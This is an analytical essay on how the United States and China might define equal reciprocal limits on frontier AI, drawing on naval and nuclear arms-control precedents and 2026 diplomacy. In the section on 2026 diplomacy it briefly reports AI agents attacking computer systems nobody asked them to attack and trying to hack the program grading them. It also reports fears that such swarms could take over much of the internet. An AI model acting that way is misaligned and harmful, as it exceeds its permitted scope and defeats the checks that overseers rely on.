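# Defining equivalent AI restraint between the United States and China

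## What reciprocal AI restraint is and why it is hard to match

Reciprocal AI restraint is an arrangement in which two states each promise to limit how they build, use or release artificial intelligence, on condition that the other does likewise. The promise can be a pause, a cap, a delay before release, or a ban on one particular use. The two states that matter most here are the United States and China. In late 2026 the United States is the leader, meaning that it has the best AI models and the most computing power, and China is the follower. (Both words describe positions. Neither is a compliment.)

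Suppose the United States and China both promise to stop all large training runs for six months. A training run is the computation that produces a new AI model, often taking weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The two promises have the same wording and dates, so they look equal.

An American negotiator could still sincerely argue that the United States gave up more. American companies had more training runs planned and had spent more on the hardware for them. They would also lose six months of a lead that took years to build, while Chinese engineers worked to catch up by any means the pledge still allowed, such as smaller experiments, better software and close study of American models already on sale. Washington also might not know if a Chinese laboratory quietly kept training.

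A Chinese negotiator could argue just as sincerely that a freeze favors the United States, because it preserves the leader's advantage. American laboratories would enter the pause with stronger models and could keep using them for research throughout. American export controls on chips would stay in force, so China would be promising not to close a gap that the United States was working to keep open.

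The American negotiator is counting the activity that a six-month pause stops, while the Chinese negotiator is counting the position that it freezes. Both are being honest, but "six months" doesn't specify which to count.

The details can make the bargain even more uneven. If "large" means larger than any run a Chinese developer can currently carry out, the pause stops American runs and no Chinese ones. It is then binding only on the American side, since a limit binds when it stops somebody from doing something they would otherwise have done. The pause also wouldn't delay a Chinese developer that is waiting for chips and could not have started its next run until the seventh month. An American company that finished a big run the week before the pause would lose little time, because it would have spent much of the next six months testing and selling the new model anyway. In all these cases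 the pause lasts six months on paper, but the effective delay, which is how much later a side reaches a given capability because of the promise, could be six months or zero.

### Basic terms

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. They measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for "floating-point operations") or in chips, converted to a common unit because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. Training a model takes compute, and running it for customers takes additional compute every day afterwards. Often the same chips can do both jobs, which makes it harder to limit one without limiting the other. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest ability any developer has reached. The term is relative, so an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model when others surpass it.

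A trained model is a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, which is then called closed. Others release *open weights*, which anyone can download, run and alter. Nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. *Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It requires many of the stronger model's answers but not its weights, so a follower can sometimes distil a closed model through ordinary customer accounts. A pause on large training runs that doesn't cover distillation therefore leaves the follower a way to keep gaining on the leader.

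*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building their own successors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it has begun. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of that year, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If that is right, the side with better models can also do research faster, and the two sides will disagree even more sharply about how much a month matters.

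A limit can take three forms. A *pause* stops an activity for a stated time. A *cap* allows the activity up to a stated level, such as an amount of compute or a score on a capability test. *Pacing* slows the growth of capability without stopping it. As Amodei describes pacing, companies would continue training but take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Pacing is probably the easiest of the three to win domestic support for, but the hardest for another country to match. An inspector can in principle establish whether a training run took place, but to establish that a country slowed down, the inspector also needs to know how fast it would have gone otherwise.

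### Four differences between the two sides

Four differences turn an identical promise into an unequal one.

American developers have more and better chips than Chinese developers, and the American government decides which of those chips China may buy. A limit on compute would therefore apply to Chinese developers who are already short of chips, partly because of American policy.

The best American models are also more capable than the best Chinese ones, by a margin that analysts usually estimate in months. A freeze at present levels would preserve that gap, while a ceiling set just above the American level would leave China room to catch up.

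The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their strongest models private, while many of the leading Chinese developers publish theirs. A ban on publishing weights would therefore mainly affect how Chinese companies do business.

The two governments also differ in how much control they have over AI developers. The Chinese government can steer a company in many ways without passing a law, whereas an American president generally needs a statute, a contract or the company's consent to bind one. Chinese officials therefore have reason to ask whether an agreement signed by the United States would bind the most important American developers, while Americans worry that they couldn't detect a Chinese breach.

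### The diplomacy of 2026

Proposals to slow AI down date back to at least 2023. Amodei thinks they made little sense then, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them during the extra time. Events in July 2026 changed the discussion. The incident that most concerns Amodei involved OpenAI and the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm with the same defects and greater ability could take over much of the internet. Employees of AI companies also published an open letter on pacing AI development.

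On 8 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause because China would not. Taken at face value, this is an argument for trying a reciprocal pledge, since a credible Chinese promise would remove the obstacle. But Bessent has also given a reason that such a promise would not address. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. Bessent has thus spoken both for a government that wants a partner in slowing down and for one that wants to stay ahead, and the two would ask for different terms.

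Amodei's essay followed on 12 September with a plan in three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei's precedent is the bank supervisor who works inside the bank. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever others did.
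- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek terms with authoritarian states as far as they can, without playing down how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

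Amodei adds that the steps need not happen strictly in order, and hopes they could provide an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

The plan met pushback in China, and grounds for it are easy to find in the text. The plan includes China at the last step, under the heading of authoritarian governments, when democratic countries may already have written the standards. Amodei also promises American readers that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". To a country that is behind, that reads as an invitation to help preserve its rival's lead. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (17 September 2026) states in the rest of its title that each country saw the other as the problem.

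*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, makes the American terms clearer. It describes the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The best-known American proposal for slowing down therefore rules out the six-month pause in the example above and keeps the chip restrictions that a Chinese negotiator would raise first. The defence is that the controls protect the lead that allows the United States to slow down. That may well be true for the United States, but it gives China no reason to sign.

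Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted China's Commerce Ministry on 24 September as saying that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it during a round of talks in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The choice of channel matters for drafting a pledge because the same people were discussing AI and tariffs, and could in principle trade concessions on one for concessions on the other.

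President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington came in the same week, amid low expectations. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted President Donald Trump as saying that "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". Trump added that China's position was the same. That claim is doubtful, because The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) reported that Xi asked for safeguards at that day's meeting and Trump resisted curbs.

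The summit's AI agreements were modest. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported no major breakthroughs from the summit as a whole, though some experts thought the working-level contacts were important in themselves.

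The plans for November show how early a stage this was. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, set out a likely agenda, which Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* republished. The two sides would discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would settle which incidents a country must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. They would also place AI governance in a wider framework, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for more countries. The agenda includes no limit on training or capability, and the two governments could hardly agree on one before agreeing what makes a model dangerous.

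Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent had told an American audience in a speech that work on a new round of dialogue had begun and that the two capitals were building a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the line or what would follow an alert. The talks had not yet taken place, and on 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still listed the next round as set for that month. Abiri suggested that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system, which is a much weaker restraint than a limit on building one.

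Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific summit. Officials had discussed making AI cooperation one of the results, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. After the meeting, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI. Xinhua's account, in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against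 AI security risks and for AI to remain always under human control, but it does not mention guardrails.

Bessent reported the most definite result the next day, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Xinhua account does not mention that agreement either, so Bessent's description is the source for its exact terms.

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have not agreed on any reciprocal limit on frontier AI development, such as a joint pause, a cap on compute or a ceiling on capability. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

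The United States and China have agreed on a warning line, a series of talks and a human decision before major military action. These measures burden a country about equally whether it is ahead or behind. Bessent came close to making this point about the military pledge when he told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne. The burden of a limit on building frontier models, by contrast, depends on how many chips a country has, how good its models already are and what it had planned to do next. The drafters of such a limit therefore have to decide what would count as equal before they can put a number in it.

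## Choosing a standard for equal restraint

A standard of equivalence is the rule two sides use to judge whether their different steps match. An invented case makes the six main candidates easier to compare. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute, the follower has 2, and the leader reaches each new level of capability 6 months before the follower.

| Standard | What each side promises | Result in the example | Side it favours |
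|---|---|---|---|
| Equal absolute cuts | To give up the same amount | Each gives up 1 unit, leaving 9 to 1. The ratio rises from 5 to 9. | Leader |
| Equal proportional cuts | To give up the same percentage | Each gives up half, leaving 5 to 1. The ratio stays at 5. | Leader, more mildly |
| Equal ceilings | To stay at or below the same level | With a ceiling of 2, the leader gives up 8 and the follower nothing. | Follower |
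| Equal delay | To reach a named capability later by the same time | Each arrives 6 months late. The lead stays at 6 months. | Leader |
| Equal cost | To bear the same loss | It depends on what a month is worth to each side. | Whichever side gets its losses believed |
| Differentiated duties with a grace period | To accept the same duty, with a later start for the follower | The follower joins a one-year pause 2 months late. The lead falls to 4 months. | Follower |

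States tend to prefer the standard that suits their position, and to change standards when their position changes. The United States refused equal naval limits in 1936, when it had more ships than Japan, but demanded equal missile limits in 1972, when it had fewer launchers than the Soviet Union. There were respectable arguments both times. Still, a useful test of any proposed pledge is whether its proposer would accept the same rule if the two sides' positions were reversed.

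### Equal absolute cuts

Cutting the same amount of compute from both sides always takes a larger share from the side with less. In the example, the first one-unit cut removes half of the follower's compute and a tenth of the leader's. No competent negotiator for the follower would agree to a second, because it would leave the follower with no compute and the leader with 8 units.

A freeze, however, is the same rule with the cut set at zero, and states do sign freezes. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the Interim Agreement, one of two accords from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Each promised not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. According to Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), the United States then had 1,054 such launchers and none under construction, while the Soviet Union had an estimated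 1,618 in operation or being built. The identical promises preserved a Soviet lead of more than 500 launchers.

The agreement also let each side finish launchers already under construction, which benefits whichever side is building more. A freeze on new AI data centres would raise the same problem with half-finished buildings, and this time the United States would have the most.

### Equal proportional cuts

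If a leader with 10 units of compute and a follower with 2 both halve their compute, the leader still has five times as much, although the difference shrinks from 8 units to 4. The leader can fairly say that both sides lost the same share, but the follower can fairly object that it has agreed to have one-fifth of the leader's compute for as long as the deal lasts.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was a major experiment with fixed ratios. Its text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limits replacement capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. Japan kept 301,320 tons of its existing ships, about 60 percent of the 500,650 tons the United States kept, which is close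 to the same 5:3 ratio.

Japan's naval planners wanted 70 percent. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history, the senior Japanese delegate, Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, accepted less in return for a limit on fortifications in the Pacific. Article XIX of the treaty barred new bases and fortifications on most American and British islands there, and on several Japanese ones, though Hawaii was exempt. An American fleet crossing the ocean to fight Japan would therefore have had no strong base near its destination. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this gave Japan naval dominance in the Western Pacific despite its lower tonnage. If so, the two countries may have been equally secure with unequal fleets.

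Many Japanese officers never accepted that reasoning. At the London conference of 1930, which extended limits to smaller warships, Japan pressed again for 70 percent. The compromise gave it 69.75 percent in these ships overall but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers, the type that admirals cared about most. To soften this, the United States agreed not to complete its last heavy cruisers until 1938, so that Japan would actually have 72.2 percent in that class in 1935 and a declining share afterwards. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the Emperor's help to get the treaty approved at home. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he eventually died of the wound.

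In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty. Its ambassador's note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, stated the government's aim as "the discontinuance of the ratio system". A press report from that month, Papers Past's *Full Security*, quotes the complaint about "our inferior ratio". Japan proposed an equal ceiling instead, with a common upper limit set as low as possible.

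The United States answered that Japan had confused two kinds of equality. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1934) supported absolute equality of national security but said that countries with different defensive needs couldn't all have equal armaments. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation in London, gave a more detailed argument in a telegram of January 1936, *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*. He argued that a country's safety depends not only on its navy but also on its army, air force, coastline, far-off possessions and distance from rivals. "Equal armaments do not insure equal security," he wrote. A country that was naturally easy to defend would be far stronger than it needed to be if its navy were as large as everyone else's.

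Davis instead proposed cutting every country's tonnage limit by the same percentage. A 20 percent cut, for example, would have lowered the American limit from 525,000 tons to 420,000 and the Japanese limit from 315,000 to 252,000. Japan would have stayed at 60 percent of the American limit, the ratio it objected to. Its delegates walked out on 15 January 1936, and the 1922 limits lapsed at the end of that year. Japan did not sign the treaty that other powers signed in March, as Davis conceded in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), and the treaty did not reduce total tonnage.

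The ratio was only one reason the treaty collapsed. By 1936 Japan had invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations, its government was afraid of its own officers, and military spending was helping its economy. But the ratio gave the treaty's opponents a number that any newspaper reader could understand, while the value of the compensating limits on bases was clear mainly to war planners. A Chinese official defending a 5-to-1 limit on compute would be in Hamaguchi's position, and would need a benefit that the public could see as easily as the ratio.

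The comparison also makes AI look easier to limit than it is in one respect. The 1922 treaty lists the ships by name and tonnage, and its drafters agreed on one definition of displacement. New software can double what an AI system does on the same hardware, which was not true of a battleship like the *Maryland*.

### Equal ceilings

A ceiling of 2 units requires the leader in the example to give up 8 of its 10 units. At a ceiling of 6, the leader gives up 4 units and the follower may triple its compute. At 10, the leader gives up only future growth, and the follower may catch up completely. An equal ceiling leads towards parity only if the follower can reach it. If the follower can't buy the chips, a ceiling of 10 works much like a freeze.

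Americans came to like equal ceilings after SALT I. The agreement froze land-based launchers and let the United States go from 656 submarine launchers to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, if each retired older launchers to make room. The starting figures for land and sea together were 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

The Nixon administration had a decent defence of these numbers. The United States was fitting each of its missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and the agreement didn't limit warheads. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American talking points, estimated that the programme would raise the Minuteman land-based force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100 without new launchers. The United States also had more long-range bombers, which the agreement didn't cover, and bases closer to its opponent.

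Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the agreement, was unpersuaded. His amendment asked the President to ensure any later treaty set limits on long-range nuclear forces at least as high for the United States as for the Soviet Union. The Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35 on 11 September 1972.

Equality is hard to vote against, and Jackson took advantage of this by leaving the unit vague. In *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), the arms control scholar Michael Krepon collected the senator's explanations from the debate. On 3 August, Jackson wanted equal numbers of land-based and sea-based missiles. By 11 August, equality meant launchers adjusted for throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, where the Soviets had the advantage. On 7 September, it covered land-based missiles, submarine missiles and intercontinental bombers together. Krepon thinks Jackson was setting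 himself up as the judge of whatever treaty came next. A critic of an AI pledge that equalizes chips could just as easily object that it should have equalized operations, electricity or model quality.

President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, settled on equal totals at Vladivostok in November 1974. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives the limit as 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could be systems with multiple warheads. It helped that the category now included bombers as well as missiles, because each country could reach the same total with the mix of forces it preferred.

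The two countries signed the resulting treaty, SALT II, in 1979. Its preamble, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, refers to "the principle of equality and equal security", which includes both Hull's standard and Japan's. The United States never ratified the treaty, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, but each government promised to observe it as long as the other did. President Ronald Reagan ended the American commitment in 1986, after accusing the Soviet Union of violations. By then, equal totals had shaped both forces for several years without a ratified treaty.

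In two later treaties, the side with more weapons accepted equal limits and made much larger cuts to reach them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set the limit at zero for a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. A limit of zero is attractive because neither side can be ahead and a single missile found after the deadline proves a violation.

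The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, gave NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact the same limits on conventional weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. RFE/RL's *Conventional Forces In Europe* lists 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters for each bloc. According to figures reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the Warsaw Pact had declared 33,191 tanks, 26,953 artillery pieces, 42,949 armoured vehicles and 8,372 aircraft. It therefore exceeded the limits by about 34,700 weapons, roughly 30 percent of that total, and had far more to destroy than NATO did.

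These are the most encouraging precedents for a Chinese negotiator who wants equal ceilings, but the Soviet Union was a leader already in retreat. Its alliance was dissolving, and it had already agreed with Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany to withdraw forces, so part of the limit covered tanks that were leaving anyway. The United States in late 2026 is not trying to leave the AI race, and its companies expect to earn money from the compute that a ceiling would take away, whereas the Soviet Union earned nothing from its tanks.

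The CFE Treaty also shows how moving equipment before signing can affect a baseline, the date and figures from which a pledge counts each side's restraint. Before it signed, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 pieces east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty* attributes this partly to withdrawals already under way and partly to a wish to avoid destroying the equipment. American officials had predicted that the treaty would force the Soviet Union to destroy some 100,000 pieces, but after the move it no longer required destroying that many. Moscow later made a political pledge about the equipment it had moved. The former Soviet states still made large cuts under the treaty, from 71,080 weapons in July 1992 to 39,581 three years later, according to the Federation. If an AI pledge counts chips on the day of signature, each government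 has a strong incentive to move chips abroad the week before. Using a past date as the baseline, and having both governments declare their chips before the negotiations get serious, would reduce the opportunity to do this.

### Equal delay

Compute is only a means of building capable models, so it may seem better to compare time directly. The effective delay for one side is

D = T(with restraint) − T(without restraint)

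where T is the date on which that side reaches a named capability. If the leader would have reached it in January and the pledge pushes the date to July, the leader's D is 6 months.

In the example, the follower would have arrived 6 months after the leader. Under the pledge, both dates move, and the new gap is

new lead = 6 + D(follower) − D(leader)

If the two delays are equal, the lead stays at 6 months, and it stays at 6 months only if they are equal. "Equal delay" and "unchanged lead" therefore describe the same outcome. "We both wait six months" is probably the fairest-sounding offer anyone could make, but it keeps the follower in second place. Even a pause that worked perfectly would clarify what the American and Chinese negotiators disagreed about without resolving it.

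The formula is still useful for calculating how many months of lead the leader gives up, which is the leader's delay minus the follower's delay. If the leader delays by 6 months, it gives up nothing when the follower also delays by 6, gives up two months when the follower delays by 4, and ends up tied when the follower does not delay. Most of the argument over fairness is about this number, and a negotiation would probably go better if both sides said what they wanted it to be.

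Equal slowing is a different thing from equal delay, and it is worse for the follower. Suppose that a pacing agreement makes both sides advance at half their normal speed. A capability that the leader would have reached in 6 months now takes 12, while the follower, which needed 12 months, now needs 24. The leader's delay is 6 months, the follower's is 12, and the lead has doubled from 6 months to 12. The follower is no further behind in ability, but it has to wait twice as long to reach whatever the leader can already do. (This assumes that each side does its own research. A follower that mostly copies the leader's published work will find that its dates move with the leader's, whatever it has signed.)

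The nearest precedent is the 1922 naval treaty's "holiday" from building battleships. The British and Japanese welcomed the idea of stopping together, then argued about the ratio of ships that would remain. An admiral could at least estimate a ship's completion date from the shipyard. In AI, T(without restraint) is the hypothetical date when a country would have reached a capability if it hadn't held back, and perhaps no one has built that capability before. Each side would have to estimate its own date, and a country that wanted credit for a large sacrifice would claim that it had been about to succeed.

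### Equal cost

One side may lose more from a month of delay than the other, in which case equal delays would not be equal restraint. Under a standard of equal loss, the length of the delay multiplied by the value lost per month must be the same for both sides.

Suppose equal restraint means that both sides lose the same amount of money, and that a month of delay costs the leader 30 units and the follower 10 because the leader sells more. If the leader waits 2 months, it loses 60 units, so the follower has to wait 6 months to lose as much. The follower, which was already poorer and behind, therefore waits three times as long, and the leader's advantage grows from 6 months to 10.

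Now suppose the follower replies that lost sales are the wrong measure, because being behind in AI threatens its national security, and that it loses 60 for each month it waits. If the leader waits 6 months, the follower now has to wait only 3, and the lead shrinks to 3 months. The chips and models are the same in both calculations. The leader can't tell whether the follower is bluffing. Both sides gain by overstating the value of a month, and neither could prove its figure even if it were honest.

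The Soviet Union tried an argument of this kind during SALT I. In a statement attached to the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, accepted that the United States and its NATO allies could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers, but said that if the allies built more, the Soviet Union could do the same. He also complained that the submarine limits, which allowed the Soviet Union 240 more launchers than the United States, "only partially" made up for its disadvantages, particularly American submarine bases overseas. So the Soviet government thought it deserved further compensation under an agreement that Jackson thought had already given it too much. The American negotiator rejected the claim, and rejected it again when Semenov repeated it on the day of signing, but the agreement survived because neither side needed the other to accept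 its view of how much these disadvantages counted.

The Washington naval bargain suggests a better way to use differences in how much each side values a concession. According to The National Interest, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes agreed to leave American island bases weak because he believed Congress would never pay to strengthen them in peacetime. The United States gave up little, and the concession was worth a great deal to Japan. If the negotiators had insisted that every concession be an equal sacrifice for both sides, they would have lost the trade that made the treaty possible. However, American naval officers complained for years that Article XIX had left them unable to protect the Philippines, so the American sacrifice was small mainly in Hughes's estimate.

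### Differentiated duties and grace periods

Under another approach, the leader accepts the duty first and the follower accepts it later, either on a fixed date or when it reaches a stated level.

The standard precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under Article 5, developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person a year could delay compliance by ten years. Richer countries later agreed to pay into a fund to help developing countries change their equipment, and China joined in 1991, after the parties had agreed on the fund. Developed countries had to end most use of chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known of these chemicals, by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined, and the protocol is usually considered the most successful environmental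 treaty.

In the AI example, suppose the leader pauses for 12 months, the follower joins after a 2-month grace period, and both resume on the same day. The leader is delayed by 12 months and the follower by 10, so the lead falls from 6 months to 4. Each month of grace shortens the lead by a month, as long as the follower keeps advancing at its usual rate. A 6-month grace period would eliminate the lead.

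The comparison with ozone also fails here. A developing country that went on using chlorofluorocarbons for ten years did some damage to a shared atmosphere, but it did not overtake the United States in anything Americans feared. The exempt countries were also small users when the treaty began, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes. China is already the world's second AI power, so a grace period long enough to be useful to Beijing would worry Washington, because it would let China gain on the United States.

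Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes this point against Plan A, a proposed agreement in the scenario *AI 2040*. Plan A would give China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the technological frontier. Friedman thinks these terms would attract Beijing but are also the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". In the delay formula, the follower wants the leader to give up a positive number of months, and the leader wants to give up none. Friedman is right that inspections can't settle this disagreement, but it is over a quantity, so the two sides could compromise on a number between 0 and 6. A leader worried about its own models might well give up one or two months for a restraint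 it believed in, though that doesn't mean any American government would.

A duty can also apply to whichever country is ahead, instead of to a named country. China Books Review's *Before parity* appeared after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding exploitable flaws in software. The essay proposes that when any new model passes a defined threshold above the state of the art, the side that developed it should observe a "defensive catch-up period". This would give defenders time to repair their systems, but wouldn't necessarily let the rival's laboratories catch up. Beijing would promise the same restraint if a Chinese model surpassed the American ones.

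Such a rule is appealing because its wording is the same for both countries and neither has to sign a document that calls China second. For now, though, it would bind only the United States. Its value to Washington depends on how likely China is to take the lead, and an American government confident of staying ahead would be accepting limits and getting nothing in return. The essay offers little hope for larger agreements. Based on the history of nuclear weapons, it predicts no credible conversation about control until Beijing has comparable capabilities.

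### How exact the exchange has to be

All these standards assume that the two sides need to match their concessions fairly closely. *Reciprocity in international relations* (Keohane, 1986) distinguishes two forms of reciprocity that differ in how closely the exchange must match. *Specific reciprocity* is an exchange of items of equivalent value between named partners, as in a well-defined treaty or a cash-on-delivery sale between two firms. In *diffuse reciprocity*, the parties define equivalence less strictly, may deal with a group instead of one partner, and rely on a shared sense of obligation, as neighbours do when they lend each other tools for twenty years without keeping a strict account.

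Keohane took the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who had distinguished economic from social exchange. In economic exchange, as Keohane summarizes it, the parties specify the benefits precisely and need no trust. In social exchange, they do each other favours in sequence, and the value of the favours stays somewhat indefinite. Keohane thought that each form of reciprocity had its own weaknesses, but that international trade institutions had found ways to combine some advantages of both.

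The United States and China don't trust each other on AI, which calls for specific reciprocity, but they can't agree on the value of what they would exchange, which specific reciprocity requires. They could still agree on specific acts without agreeing on what those acts are worth. A mutual promise not to start a training run above a set size before June is precise enough for an inspector to check, even if the two governments would give completely different accounts of what they had given up. SALT I was a bargain of this sort. The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's launchers, and each had its own explanation of why the numbers were acceptable.

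A pledge like that needs safeguards in case either country increasingly feels cheated. The Interim Agreement ran for only five years, required both countries to keep negotiating, and let either withdraw on six months' notice if its supreme interests were in danger. Both also promised to observe its terms from the date of signature, before it took effect, which removed the temptation to build quickly in the meantime. AI negotiators could borrow most of these terms directly, but not the five-year duration.

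### What the arms treaties could take for granted

The arms treaties depended on counting objects that changed little afterward. A missile silo counted in 1972 was still one silo in the same place in 1976, and a satellite could photograph it. SALT I relied on this kind of outside observation, and each side promised not to interfere with it or deliberately hide launchers.

Even so, the limits did not control quality. After the 1922 treaty restricted battleships, the powers raced to build cruisers, and after SALT I restricted launchers, the United States put more warheads on each one. The parties needed new conferences to deal with each problem, and they had years to hold them.

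AI developers keep improving their software, so each unit of compute can do more over time. Suppose that better methods double the output of each unit every year, and that the two sides halve their compute, from 10 and 2 units to 5 and 1. A year later, the reduced amounts can do what 10 and 2 units did when the pledge began. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to halve their compute again every year. Under a fixed limit on compute, capability can therefore keep rising, at a rate that neither government controls or can measure very well.

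The improvement may not be equal either. If the leader has better methods and keeps them secret, it can get more capability from 2 units than the follower can, so an equal ceiling on chips would still let the leader build more capable systems. Limits on missile launchers had a similar problem, because some missiles could carry more warheads than others. But each side could make a reasonable estimate of how many warheads fitted on the other's missiles. A better training method would be harder to detect, because it might exist only in a file of code and the heads of a few engineers.

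Nuclear negotiators also had a reason to tolerate unequal numbers. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, and a few hundred extra launchers did not change that. Nobody has identified a comparable level of AI capability at which a country can stop worrying about its rival's lead. If AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors, a small lead may grow, and losing a month of progress could set a country back more if it happens early.

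This affects how long any agreed standard can last. A five-year term suited missiles because the balance in 1977 would still resemble the balance in 1972. For frontier AI, the leader's 10 units, the follower's 2 and the 6 months between them could all be wrong within a year. When the parties agree on the standard, they would also need to agree on how to recalculate these figures, who does it and how often. Otherwise the side that gains from the old figures will refuse to discuss changing them.

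## Measuring the two positions and the cost of the same pause

The hypothetical leader in the last section had five times the follower's compute and a lead of 6 months. The real figures are similar. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, and the best public American models are about four to seven months ahead of China's on most tests. But both estimates are uncertain enough that the true values could change which pledge looks fair, and neither directly measures what each country would lose by pausing.

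### Shares of computing power

The most useful recent estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and models. It counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same arithmetic. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself.

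Epoch got these shares from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so trade data show a good deal about where they go next. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study, put the American share of new compute at 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of its compute, because China's chips are weaker on average. A pledge that counted chips without converting them to compute would therefore nearly double China's apparent share.

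Older estimates are still cited. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 percent, the source of the familiar fivefold advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* used a tenfold advantage. These estimates rest on different methods, so they shouldn't be read as a trend.

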